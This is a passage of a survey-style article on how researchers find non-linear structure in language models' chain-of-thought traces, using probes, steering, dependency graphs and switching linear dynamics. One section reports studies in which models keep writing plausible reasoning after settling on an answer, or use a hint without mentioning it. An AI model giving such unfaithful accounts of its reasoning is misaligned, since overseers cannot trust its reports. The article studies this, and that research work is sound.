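# Non-linear structure in chain-of-thought reasoning and methods for discovering it

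## Reasoning traces, activations and three meanings of "non-linear"

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes out intermediate steps before giving an answer. The text of those steps is the reasoning trace. A model that has to count something may write a plan, a few partial counts, a correction and a check before the result. The steps are written in order, but a step can use a result from much earlier, and a correction can undo several steps at once. The model's activations, the internal numbers that change as it writes, also do not seem to follow one simple rule from step to step.

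Researchers call both of these things "non-linear", and they also use the word for the way a model stores a piece of information. The three claims concern different objects, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Stating them exactly requires some knowledge of how a model generates a trace.

### How a model writes a trace

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around it picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) writes the probability of a whole text as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. The same procedure produces both the reasoning and the answer. The reasoning trace is the earlier part of the output, and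 it can influence the answer because it is part of the input by the time the model generates the answer.

Between the input and the prediction lie the layers. At each token position the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers (1,536 of them in one small model, several thousand in larger ones), and every layer adds something to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update as

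h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ − 1) + attention update + feed-forward update.

At each position, the model keeps a vector that is a running sum of updates from attention and feed-forward networks. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, while the feed-forward network processes each position separately. An activation is the value of this sum at a given layer and position. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector, multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Although the updates are added together, attention and the feed-forward network compute them with non-linear functions, so the model as a whole is not a linear function of its input. Adding updates makes it plausible, but does not establish, that an activation is a sum of separate pieces.

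### Base models and reasoning models

A base model has been trained only to predict text, but it will often write out reasoning steps if the prompt asks for them. A reasoning model has been trained further so that it writes long traces by default. There are two main ways to do this further training.

The first is reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) started from a base model and gave it questions with checkable answers. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. A response received one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning between a pair of tags, and training favoured the responses that scored above the average of the 16. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer. At one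 point, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reflections.

That model was DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The better-known DeepSeek-R1 was trained in more stages, which Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*. DeepSeek first trained the base model to imitate collected traces, some of which human annotators had corrected, and then applied reinforcement learning. It then started again from the base model, training it on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others before another round of reinforcement learning. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues warn that patterns in R1's traces that look human may come from this curated data.

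The second route is distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the traces of a larger one. R1 has 671 billion parameters. According to *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), its distilled versions have 1.5 to 70 billion and are built on Qwen and Llama models. Much of the research on activations uses these distilled models, presumably because they fit on ordinary research hardware, so it is largely research on models that learned to reason by imitation.

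### One trace, cut into steps

Suppose we ask a reasoning model how many of the integers from 1 to 30 are divisible by 2 or 3. It might write the following.

1. Count the multiples of 2, count the multiples of 3, and add.
2. There are 15 multiples of 2.
3. There are 10 multiples of 3.
4. The sum is 25.
5. Wait, that counts 6 twice.
6. There are 5 multiples of 6.
7. 25 − 5 = 20.
8. Check the method on 1 to 6: it gives 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, which is right.
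9. The answer is 20.

The example is invented, but its structure is typical. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 first restates the problem, then works out an interim answer (here steps 1 to 4), then reconsiders its work in one or more cycles (steps 5 to 7, and again in step 8), and finally commits to a final answer. Real traces are longer and more repetitive. In one trace from their paper, on seating eight people round a table, the model reached the correct answer, 720, early and was still trying other approaches in its twentieth cycle.

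The steps here are already numbered, but in a real trace researchers have to decide where each step begins and ends, and there is no agreed rule. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, split traces into sentences because they considered tokens too fine a unit and paragraphs too coarse. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, split them at line breaks. *TRACES* (2026) does the same, but lists this choice among its limitations and adds that methods that place the breaks dynamically are slower or need more access to the model. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, instead asked the model to label its steps "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on. This request is less artificial than it sounds, since one Llama model, given no instruction about format,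 used such markers in 64.5% of its responses to school mathematics problems.

None of these rules tracks units of thought reliably. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1's line breaks do not consistently match separate units of thought. They read traces by hand to draw up categories, then had GPT-4o apply these to 400 traces and checked its work. The choice of splitting rule affects every later analysis. If the model had written "Wait, that counts 6 twice, and there are 5 multiples of 6", a sentence splitter would have put a correction and a calculation in the same step, and any method that sorts steps by type would have had to label that step as one or the other.

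### Why the text may not be enough

The text of a trace may not match what the model did, which is a problem for studying the order of the steps from the text alone. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information that the model relied on to reach its answer. A faithful trace can still be incorrect, since steps 1 to 4 above could be an accurate record of a mistake.

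The most direct recent evidence comes from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), which compared traces with internal states step by step for nine models on seven reasoning benchmarks. Models more often kept producing plausible reasoning after settling on an answer internally than produced traces that openly contradicted their internal states. In the example, a model might have settled on 20 at step 7 or, because the sum is so easy, before step 1. The trace would read the same either way, and step 8 would look like a check even though the answer did not depend on it.

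Reasoning traces are still worth reading. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models used a hint from the prompt without mentioning it, but also work that found traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to get the task right. If that holds, traces on hard problems deserve more trust than traces on easy ones. But readers cannot tell from the text alone whether a trace is faithful, so researchers also examine the activations.

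### From a step to a vector

A step has many tokens, and each token has an activation at every layer. To compare steps, researchers pick a layer and reduce each step's activations there to one vector. A trace's trajectory is the sequence of these vectors.

There are three common ways to represent a reasoning step as a single activation vector. Sun and colleagues use the activation at the step's last token, just before the next "Step" marker. Zhang and colleagues use a close variant, feeding the finished response back through the model and taking the activation at the line break separating steps. Venhoff and colleagues average the activations over all the tokens in the step.

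The argument for using the last token is that it is the only position that can draw on the entire step, since attention only covers the current and earlier positions. But the model also uses this position to predict what follows. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) compared averages with last tokens for finding the step at which an AI agent's run went wrong. On one data set, its method picked the right step 47.6% of the time with averages and 29.6% with last tokens. The paper attributes the difference to the last token mostly reflecting what comes next.

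Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They had a model describe the scene in a picture caption, and measured whether captions of similar pictures had similar vectors. The average over the generated tokens did better than any single token. On mathematics and science questions, a blend of the first, middle and final thirds of the response did better than any single third. Averaging over the prompt tokens brought no such gain. However, the averages covered passages of 128 tokens, and a step is usually much shorter.

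The evidence favours averaging activations over a step's tokens to identify what the step contains. The activation at the last token or the delimiter may well be better for predicting what the model will do next (continue, backtrack or stop), for the same reason that it is worse for identifying the step's content. Results obtained with different methods are not directly comparable, even when papers call both "the step's activation".

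### Order, dynamics and encoding

**Order.** Let P(i) be the set of earlier steps that step i uses. A trace is linear in order if each step after the first uses only the step just before it, and non-linear if some step uses any other earlier step. The example is non-linear because step 3 uses the plan in step 1 but not step 2, and step 7 uses the 25 from step 4 and the 5 from step 6. Drawing an arrow from each step to the steps that use it gives a dependency graph.

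**Dynamics.** Let h(1), h(2), … be the trajectory. The dynamics are linear if one matrix A and one vector b satisfy

h(t + 1) ≈ A h(t) + b

at every step, and non-linear if no single pair does. This needs a qualification. The example has nine steps and so eight transitions, and in a space of 1,536 dimensions some A and b will almost always fit eight transitions perfectly. The claim only has content for a large set of traces, with a test on traces that played no part in the fit. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) made one such global fit between sentence activations and found that the errors bunched around several sizes instead of one, which is its motive for splitting a trajectory into regimes, each with a linear rule of its own.

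A property of a step, such as whether it corrects an earlier one, is **linearly encoded** in the activation h if some direction w and constant b make w · h + b equal the property to within a stated error. It is **non-linearly encoded** if h contains the information but no such w and b exist.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models do use directions in this way. An activation is then roughly a sum, h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each d is the direction for some concept and each a measures how strongly that concept is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which every feature that a model uses is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. Known counterexamples refute the strong version. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and others place numbers on a spiral.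 The weak version can't be refuted, because any counterexample can count as one of the features it doesn't cover.

Their remedy is to replace the general question with one about a single feature, in one model, at one layer, on one dataset. An early experiment by Nanda and colleagues (2023), which Lee and colleagues recount, shows why. Nanda and colleagues took a small model trained on records of the board game Othello and tried to predict the colour of each piece from weighted sums of the model's activations. Accuracy was only 62 to 75%. It rose to 99% when they instead predicted whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model encoded this second property linearly, but the researchers had not thought of it first.

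Similarly, no single direction puts the circle of weekdays in order, because projecting a circle onto a line places days from opposite sides near each other. Yet a linear classifier with seven weighted sums, one per day, could tell all seven apart without error. The claim that no single direction encodes a feature is therefore weaker than the claim that linear methods cannot recover it, and papers that report non-linear encoding do not always make clear which they mean.

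### The basic linear tools

Principal component analysis needs no labels. It subtracts the average from a collection of activations and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Keeping the first few dozen directions gives a compact version of the data. Sun and colleagues keep 128 directions, then train a classifier to predict from the late steps of a trace whether its answer will be right. The method ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, but a direction with little variation may still matter a great deal to the model's computation.

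A linear probe needs labels. It is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, with weights fitted to examples in which the property is known and accuracy measured on separate examples. Sun and colleagues trained probes to identify from the activation which step the model had reached. For Step 1, the probes were more than 99% accurate at every layer, in a base model and in two further-trained versions of it. Probes trained on shuffled labels were 59% accurate. Such a comparison is essential because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a probe can find some pattern in almost anything.

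A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, and Lee and colleagues criticise the literature for often conflating the two. Researchers usually test for use by steering, in which they add a direction v to the activations while the model writes, so that h becomes h + αv for some strength α, and observe how the text changes. A simple choice for v is the average activation over examples with a behaviour minus the average over examples without it. To remove a direction w of length one, they subtract the activation's component along it, so that h becomes h − w(w · h). Zhang and colleagues removed a direction for reflection that they had found with a sparse autoencoder (a small network that learns recurring directions without labels). In the example they print, the trace lost its self-checking phrases and got shorter, and the final answer stayed the same.

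Steering experiments also suggest that a structure found in a distilled model's activations may not exist in a model trained with reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues steered base models towards reasoning behaviours, using a reasoning model's internal states to decide which behaviour to use and when. This closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models when the reasoning model was trained with reinforcement learning, but about 11% when it was distilled. They interpret this to mean that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation adds new ones. Steering closed more of the gap for larger distilled models (15 to 20% at 14 and 32 billion parameters), so size explains part of the difference, but the models trained with reinforcement learning were still well ahead at equal size.

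### A branching trace can have a linear encoding

All these tools assume that directions in activation space have meaning. That assumption can still hold for a trace full of branches and corrections, because a non-linear order of steps does not require a non-linear encoding. Suppose that the activation at step 6 holds the 25 along one direction and the 5 along another. Step 7 draws on two separate earlier steps, so the order is non-linear, but the subtraction it performs is a weighted sum.

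Other combinations are possible too. A model could count forward through the days of the week, one day per step, with the days represented on a circle. Each step uses only the one before, and the same rotation matrix maps each day to the next, so the dynamics are exactly linear, but no single direction encodes the day. A model could also square a number at every step (2, 4, 16, 256) and store it along one direction, with nothing else in the activation. The order is then a chain and the encoding is linear, but no fixed A and b produce the sequence.

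These toy cases prove only that something can be non-linear in one sense but not another. There is also evidence from real models for order and encoding. In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) took logic puzzles whose proofs branch and merge, showed a model each puzzle with one statement from its proof, and averaged the activations over that statement. Simple probes, each using a single direction, then predicted how deep in the proof the statement lay, how far it was from another statement, and whether an arrow joined the two. In a 14-billion-parameter model, all three worked best around layer 25. Performance fell sharply when the researchers left out the puzzle or replaced the activations with word counts, and almost disappeared when they shuffled the labels.

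So a position in a branching structure can be readable along a direction. The result is clearest for depth, because the probes for distance and for arrows include a non-linear step. They take the absolute difference between two activations, entry by entry, before forming the weighted sum. The model in this test was also reading statements from a finished proof, not writing its own reasoning.

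## How the steps of a trace depend on one another

The dependency graph of the 1-to-30 example has nine nodes, one per step, and eleven edges, each running from a step to a later step that uses it.

```
1 ──→ 2 ──→ 4 ──→ 5 ──→ 6 ──→ 7 ──→ 8 ──→ 9
└───→ 3 ──↗ └────────────────↗└──────────↗
```

Four of the edges skip at least one step: 1→3, 2→4, 4→7 and 7→9. The longest, 4→7, skips the objection in step 5 and the count in step 6. The graph of a trace that is linear in order is a chain, so nine steps would have only eight edges, each joining one step to the next.

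A trace branches where a step has more than one outgoing edge, as steps 1, 4 and 7 do here. It merges where a step has more than one incoming edge. Step 4 merges the two counts, step 7 merges the 25 and the 5, and step 9 merges the result and the check.

Backtracking is harder to identify from the arrows. A trace backtracks when it abandons a line of reasoning and continues from an earlier step. Step 3 returns to the plan in step 1 without backtracking, because it carries out the second half of the plan and step 2 remains in use. Steps 5 to 7 don't quite backtrack either, since they correct the 25 instead of discarding it. If step 5 had read "Wait, that counts 6 twice, so I'll list the numbers one by one", the trace would have backtracked, dropping steps 2 to 4 and starting again from the question. The arrows can look much the same in all these cases, so most methods also label them.

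In a tree, every step after the first has exactly one incoming edge, which may come from any earlier step. A directed acyclic graph allows any number of incoming edges. "Acyclic" means that no path of edges leads back to its own start, which is always true here because edges only run forward through the text. Every chain is a tree, and every tree is a directed acyclic graph, but the example is neither a chain nor a tree. A tree on nine steps has eight edges, so a method that builds trees must drop three of the example's eleven, one at each merge. At step 7, it would have to drop either the 25 or the 5, even though the subtraction uses both.

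### Trees built from the text

The simplest starting point is the text of a single trace, though researchers also build graphs from activations or pool many traces into one graph. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes LCoT2Tree, a tool that turns a long trace into a tree. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, first condenses the trace into a short numbered sketch of its main stages. The tool then cuts the full trace into "thoughts" at phrases such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Let me verify". DeepSeek-V3 matches each thought to one or more stages of the sketch and labels its relation to the previous thought as continuation, exploration, backtracking or verification.

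Finally, the tool places the thoughts in the tree. If a thought belongs to a later stage than the most recent node, the tool puts it beneath that node. Otherwise, the tool goes back to the latest node that is one stage earlier than the thought and starts a new branch there. A thought that covers several stages becomes several nodes in a row.

A node is therefore the text between two cue phrases, and its parent depends on stage numbers rather than on which earlier results the thought uses. In the example, the first cue is the "Wait" in step 5, so steps 1 to 4 would form one thought. The tree could at most lay these steps out in a row, so its shape would not show that the total comes from adding two separate counts.

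Jiang and colleagues tested whether the trees help predict if a response is correct. They collected responses from five reasoning models on four benchmarks, half of them right and half wrong, so that guessing would score 50%. A simple classifier given only the length of a response averaged 67% to 72%, depending on the model. A graph neural network (a network that takes a graph's nodes and edges as input) averaged 71% to 77% using the tree. The gain was largest on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, at 7 to 15 percentage points. For DeepSeek-R1 on coding problems, there was almost no gain (81.75% against 81.80%).

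The comparison favors the trees because the baseline's input is a single number, while the network's is a whole labelled graph, which also reflects the number of thoughts and how often the model wrote "Wait". A baseline that counted cue phrases would better test whether the arrangement of the thoughts matters.

*Playing Psychic* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) built similar trees for programming tasks. A language model attaches each segment of a trace to one earlier segment, as a continuation, a contrast or a rephrasing. Fang and colleagues then trained a random forest (a vote among many small decision trees) to predict whether the program or output was correct. It used features of the tree, such as its depth and how much it branches, and features of the text, such as its length, vocabulary and segment labels. Its predictions were right up to 89% of the time.

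They also made harder tasks by feeding one program's output into another. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy at filling in missing code fell from 69% on single programs to 17% on pairs. The classifier remained about as accurate on these pairs as before, although it was trained only on single programs. However, the classifier's 89% accuracy is hard to interpret because its features mix structure with length and wording, and some outcomes are very lopsided. R1 solved 94% of the single-program tasks on one benchmark, so always predicting success there would be 94% accurate.

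### How common merging is

None of these trees can represent a merge. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) allows a step to have any number of incoming edges. Its nodes are sentences, or parts of a sentence when those parts serve different functions. Step 8 of the example would probably become at least two nodes, one for the plan to check the method and one for the check itself.

Each node has one of eight labels, such as planning, reasoning, reflection or assumption, and each edge has one of fourteen. An "execute" edge runs from a plan to the step that carries it out, an "infer" edge from a premise to its result, and an "attack" edge from a statement to a later one that contradicts or corrects it. Annotators can use such labels to distinguish two relations that look the same in the drawing above. Step 7 takes a number from step 6, while step 5 only prompts step 6.

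Four of the researchers annotated 31 traces by hand, with two annotators per trace. Their agreement was high, at 0.89 for node labels and 0.92 for edges on a scale (Krippendorff's alpha) where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the annotators also wrote the paper and were given traces already divided into the same nodes. Gemini models then annotated 1,260 traces from three reasoning models and two ordinary ones. Against the hand-made annotations, the automatic edges had an F1 score of 0.65. (F1 combines the share of true edges that the model found with the share of its edges that were true.) When the researchers instead corrected a sample of the automatic output, the score was 0.87. People who correct a draft tend to leave much of it unchanged, so 0.65 is the safer estimate.

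In the automatic graphs, the average node has between 1.3 and 2.0 incoming edges, depending on the model and the task. In a tree, this average is always just below 1. A tree on the same nodes would therefore omit at least 23% of the edges at the low end of that range and half at the high end.

The graphs also show that 79.6% of erroneous steps in the reasoning models' traces had no path to the final answer. Another 6.0% had a path to a correct answer, and the remaining 14.4% had a path to a wrong one. Models checked their work in the middle of a solution about three times as often as they rechecked a finished answer (19.1 versus 6.1 times per trace). When a mid-solution check led to an explicit correction, 84% of the corrected steps were valid, compared with 64% of the original steps.

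Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, also built directed acyclic graphs, but found a much more linear structure. They processed about 180,000 traces from three families of models to train a model that scores the quality of reasoning. They split each trace into steps at words such as "so" and "but", and used DeepSeek-V3.2 to choose each step's parents from the steps on the current path and the ends of other branches. They then collapsed unbranched runs of steps into single nodes. They observed that merging was relatively rare, and that most traces were mainly linear with occasional branches.

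This analysis covers far more traces than ReasoningFlow does, so it deserves weight, but the labelling prompt partly determined the result. The prompt described merging as rare, instructed the model to prefer "continue" when in doubt, and did not count a step as a merge if it combined results from the current path. Under those rules the sum in step 4 and the subtraction in step 7 are both continuations, and the first seven steps of the example would probably collapse into a single node. Zhang and colleagues checked their verdicts on which of two traces was better, and human experts agreed with 90% of them, excluding ties, but that check does not cover the edges.

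The two studies also use "merge" differently. For Zhang and colleagues, a merge joins separate approaches to a problem. In one of their examples, the model differentiates x³eˣ from the definition of a derivative, tries the product rule as well, and notes that both methods give the same result. Such merges may well be rare even if steps often use two earlier results, in which case both studies could be right. ReasoningFlow's averages fit this explanation, since they imply that a typical step draws on only one or two others.

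### Reasoning states and the shape of the task

In all the graphs so far, a model that derives the same fact twice produces two nodes. In *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each node is instead a state of the solution, which consists of an intermediate result or a hypothesis and everything established on the way to it. Steps are operations on the tree of states rather than nodes in it.

A language model translates each step into one of seven operations: derive, assume, verify, prune, confirm, restate, or a catch-all for steps without content. It writes the content in a fixed notation, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" are written the same way. An ordinary program then replays the operations. A derivation adds a node under the one it depends on, an assumption opens a branch, and pruning closes a branch. When a step verifies or restates a result, the program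 records it on the existing node for that result.

The program also has the rules of the task, so it can work out whether a branch could still have led to a solution when the model left it. This helps to distinguish sensible backtracking from giving up too soon. Words such as "Alternatively" mark a switch but don't show whether it was justified, and half of the switches they flagged were away from a branch that could no longer lead to a solution. However, experts confirmed only 32% of the steps that ARBOR flagged as abandoning a promising line, compared with 78% of those it flagged as unsupported deductions.

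These failures have different consequences. Traces by Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, had 2.9 times the odds of a wrong answer when they contained a derivation that the established facts did not permit, compared with traces of the same length on the same task. So although most errors in ReasoningFlow's graphs never reached the answer, a trace that contains one may still be more likely to end in a wrong answer. Abandoning a hypothesis that was still viable barely changed the odds of a wrong answer (a factor of 1.07), but the model typically worked on other things for 21% of the trace before returning to it.

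ARBOR builds a tree, so each node has only one parent. This restriction loses less information in ARBOR than in LCoT2Tree, because each ARBOR node stores the results on the path above it, which could include both numbers needed for a subtraction. ARBOR's larger limitation is its lack of generality, because someone has to specify the facts, moves and rules of each task. This is feasible for puzzles but much harder for open-ended mathematics or argument.

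Li and colleagues found that the shape of the tree differed across three kinds of task. Logic-grid puzzles, like the one about Bob's house, gave a deep chain that split at the few points where the model assumed a case. The 24 Game, where the aim is to combine given numbers to make 24, gave a shallow tree, with separate attempts branching from the same start. Planning tasks gave a chain that rarely branched. How linear a trace looks therefore depends partly on the task.

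A task can also have a tree structure that no single trace shows. In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) treat each step of reasoning as a choice among several options. Their tree contains every sequence of choices the model could make, and its leaves are the possible answers. Each trace is one path from the root to a leaf, so it is a chain in this tree even if its dependency graph is not.

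They use the tree to work out when reasoning in steps should help. By their argument, the error in choosing among m options grows as m^(2/d), where d is the number of dimensions that the inputs effectively occupy. Choosing among N answers at once then has an error proportional to N^(2/d). Suppose the model instead makes n successive choices, with m₁, …, mₙ options whose product is N. The chance of going wrong somewhere is at most the sum of the separate errors, which is proportional to

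m₁^(2/d) + m₂^(2/d) + … + mₙ^(2/d).

For a fixed N, this sum is smallest when every choice has the same number of options, m. That gives ln N / ln m choices and a total of (ln N / ln m) · m^(2/d), which is smallest at m = e^(d/2).

With d = 3, the error is lowest when each step has about 4.5 options, so adding steps reduces the error up to a point and then increases it. For 4,096 possible answers, leaving out the common constant, the error is 256 with a single choice, 32 with two choices among 64 options, 15.1 with six choices among 4, and 19.0 with twelve choices among 2.

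These comparisons are between bounds, and in the basic case they assume that no two paths lead to the same answer. Nadgir and colleagues confirmed the power law for image classification and synthetic data. Their evidence for language models is less direct. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B was less uncertain about each next token in a worked solution than about the answer when it had to answer immediately.

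### Measuring dependence by intervention

Sampling other paths from a tree of choices can also show what a particular step does. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with a distilled 14-billion-parameter version of R1. They picked ten competition mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

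To measure the importance of a sentence Sᵢ, they have the model continue the trace 100 times from just after it. They also have it continue 100 times from just before it, so that the model writes some other sentence, Tᵢ, in its place. If Tᵢ happens to mean the same as Sᵢ, the comparison is uninformative, so they keep only the continuations in which the two differ enough in meaning, as measured by a separate model that compares sentences. The importance is

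importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ],

where A′ is the final answer without Sᵢ, A is the final answer with it, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For distributions p and q it is the sum over answers a of p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)), and it is zero when they are identical.

Step 5 of the example is "Wait, that counts 6 twice". Suppose that 95% of continuations end in 20 and 5% in 25 with this step, while 40% end in 20 and 60% in 25 when a different sentence replaces it. The importance of step 5 is then 0.4 ln(0.4/0.95) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.05), or about 1.14.

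Step 2 would probably score close to zero. If the model wrote something else in place of "There are 15 multiples of 2", it would almost certainly count them a little later and reach the same answer. Yet step 4 uses the 15. The measure finds steps that change the final answer, so it can miss a step that supplies a necessary number.

An older measure interrupts the trace after each sentence and forces the model to answer immediately. Calculations shift the answer most by this measure. When Bogdan and colleagues measured importance by resampling instead, sentences that make a plan, express doubt or backtrack scored highest, and sentences that recall facts or calculate scored lower.

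In one trace, the measures disagree about a sentence's importance. The model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, and it was at first heading for 20. Its thirteenth sentence began converting the number to decimal instead, and the share of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer at that sentence did not reveal the sentence's importance, presumably because the model had not yet done the conversion.

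The same continuations also give a score for each pair of sentences. The score is the probability that a later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appears when Sᵢ is kept, minus the probability that it appears when Sᵢ is replaced. It measures the total effect of one sentence on another, including any effect through the sentences between them.

Bogdan and colleagues also examined the model's attention, which is computed by many parallel units called heads. For each head, they averaged the attention between every pair of sentences. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate attention from much of the later trace on a few earlier sentences. Largely the same heads did this in both halves of the problem set (a correlation of 0.67), and the sentences they concentrated on were mostly plans, doubts and checks. But attention to a sentence does not establish that the model uses it,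 and a sentence's position in the trace also affects how much attention it receives.

Their last measure aims to isolate direct effects. They block all later attention to one sentence and record how much the model's predictions change in each later sentence. In the base-16 trace, this method linked sentence 12, a decision to recheck the 20, to sentence 43, which states that 20 and 19 conflict. The link, if real, spans 31 sentences, much further than any edge in the 1-to-30 example.

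The measures agree only loosely. Blocking attention and resampling gave positively correlated scores in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average rank correlation was 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues regard this agreement as substantial, given that one method measures direct effects and the other total effects, and that resampling is noisy. Even so, for most pairs of sentences, one score would be little help in predicting the other. Blocking attention also puts the model in a situation unlike any in its training, which may distort the result.

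### What an annotated edge stands for

Annotators draw an edge because the text makes more sense that way, which does not establish that the model itself depended on the earlier step. Lee and colleagues tested how well annotated edges match the model's dependencies. They took traces by QwQ, a reasoning model, on competition mathematics and tried to predict ReasoningFlow's edges from attention-blocking scores. The scores predicted the edges better than chance, but not much better than linking each step to the few steps nearest to it. They conclude that causal dependencies inside the model do not reflect the structure of the text.

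That may be too strong, because blocking attention can miss a real dependence. If we block step 4 of the example, the model can still add the 15 and the 10 from steps 2 and 3 when it gets to step 7. The score for the edge 4→7 could then be low even if the model normally takes the 25 directly from step 4. The automatic edges are also noisy, with an F1 score of 0.65. Zhong and colleagues' probes did recover arrows between statements from a model's activations, at least for finished proofs.

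Still, high agreement between annotators is evidence only that they see the same structure. Agreement would be just as high if the model's answer had been fixed before it wrote the first step. Bogdan and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to list the earlier sentences each sentence depends on, and to make sure that a path leads from earlier sentences to the final answer. A graph made under that instruction would connect the reasoning to the answer even if the reasoning had no effect on the answer.

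The edge 8→9 in the example has this problem. A reader draws it because a successful check supports the answer, but the model would very likely still answer 20 if we removed step 8. Annotated edges are good evidence about the written argument. The finding that most errors go unused is also about the written argument, so an error with no path to the answer may still have influenced what the model wrote next. Researchers need an intervention to claim that the model relied on a step, and existing interventions agree too poorly with one another to confirm or rule out most individual edges.

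## Why one linear rule does not predict the next activation

A dependency graph shows which earlier steps each step uses, but not how the activations change from one step to the next. If these changes followed one linear rule, a single matrix A and vector b would predict every activation from the previous one.

For the global fit in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh used about 9,800 traces from eight language models, none of them a reasoning model. The tasks were mostly common-sense questions, with some school mathematics. They recorded the final-layer activation at the end of each sentence, which gave about 40,000 transitions between sentences. Their best single rule had an R² of about 0.51. (R² is the share of the variance that a prediction accounts for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average.)

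The rule missed about half the variance, but that alone doesn't show that the dynamics are non-linear. Token sampling is partly random, so the same activation can lead to many different next sentences, and no rule could predict all of that variation. A linear rule might also do better if it used the last two activations instead of one.

An R² of 0.51 does not necessarily mean that one activation carries much information about the next. The fit minimises the error in the change between activations, but the paper does not specify whether R² is a share of the variance in that change or in the next activation. Suppose it is the change, and successive activations are unrelated but scattered around the same average. An unusually high value would then tend to precede a lower one, and a rule that always predicts a return to the average would have an R² of exactly 0.5.

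### Four rules instead of one

The errors of the single rule fell into several clusters, which Carson and Reisizadeh took as a sign of separate regimes. Four clusters gave a good balance between fit and simplicity, so they combined four regimes in a switching linear dynamical system:

h(t + 1) = h(t) + V [ M_z Vᵀh(t) + b_z ] + ε_z

P(next regime is j, given that this one is i) = T_ij

The regime at step t is z. V holds 40 directions from a principal component analysis, so Vᵀh(t) reduces the activation to 40 coordinates. The regime's matrix M_z and vector b_z turn these coordinates into a predicted change, and V maps that change back to the activation's full number of dimensions. The spread of the noise ε_z depends on the regime. The transition matrix T holds the probabilities of moving from each regime to each other one or staying in the same one.

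The regimes are hidden, so Carson and Reisizadeh estimated them together with the rules. Their method, expectation-maximization, starts from rough guesses and alternates between two calculations. The first computes the probability that each regime produced each transition in each trace. A regime gets a high probability if its rule predicts the transition well and it is likely to occur between the regimes before and after. The second refits each regime's rule by least squares, weighting each transition by its probability of belonging to that regime, and re-estimates T from the expected number of switches. Each round makes the data at least as likely under the model as the previous round did, and the fitting stops when the improvement is negligible. The result can depend on the initial guesses.

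In its main comparison, the paper reports an R² of 0.68 for four regimes and 0.51 for the single rule. Its ablation study, which removes one component at a time, gives a higher figure for what appears to be the same model.

| Model | R² |
|---|---|
| Four regimes, 40 dimensions | 0.74 |
| Four regimes, all dimensions | 0.60 |
| One regime, 40 dimensions | 0.58 |
| Single linear rule, all dimensions | 0.51 |
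| Four regimes, each with a fixed change | 0.35 |

The fairest baseline is a single regime in the same 40 dimensions, and switching between regimes adds 0.16 to its score. In the last row's model, the predicted change depends on the regime but not on the current activation. Its low score suggests that regimes are of little use without their linear rules.

Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that the regimes are phases such as breaking down a problem, synthesising an answer, exploring, and getting stuck in a loop. They don't report testing this against labelled steps. The average trace in their data also has only about four transitions, so any phases in it would have to be few or short.

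The clusters of errors could also come from pooling the models, even if each model followed a single linear rule of its own. The paper describes one fit to transitions from all eight models, and its transfer results suggest that the models follow different rules. A system fitted to Llama-2-70B on school mathematics had an R² of 0.73 on the same model and task and 0.65 on a different task, but only 0.48 on Mistral-7B.

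### Regimes inferred in hindsight

A switching model can also look better than it is if the regime labels depend on the activation they help predict. For example, suppose a point on a line moves by +1 in one regime and by −1 in the other. The regime persists from one step to the next with probability 0.8, and there is no other noise.

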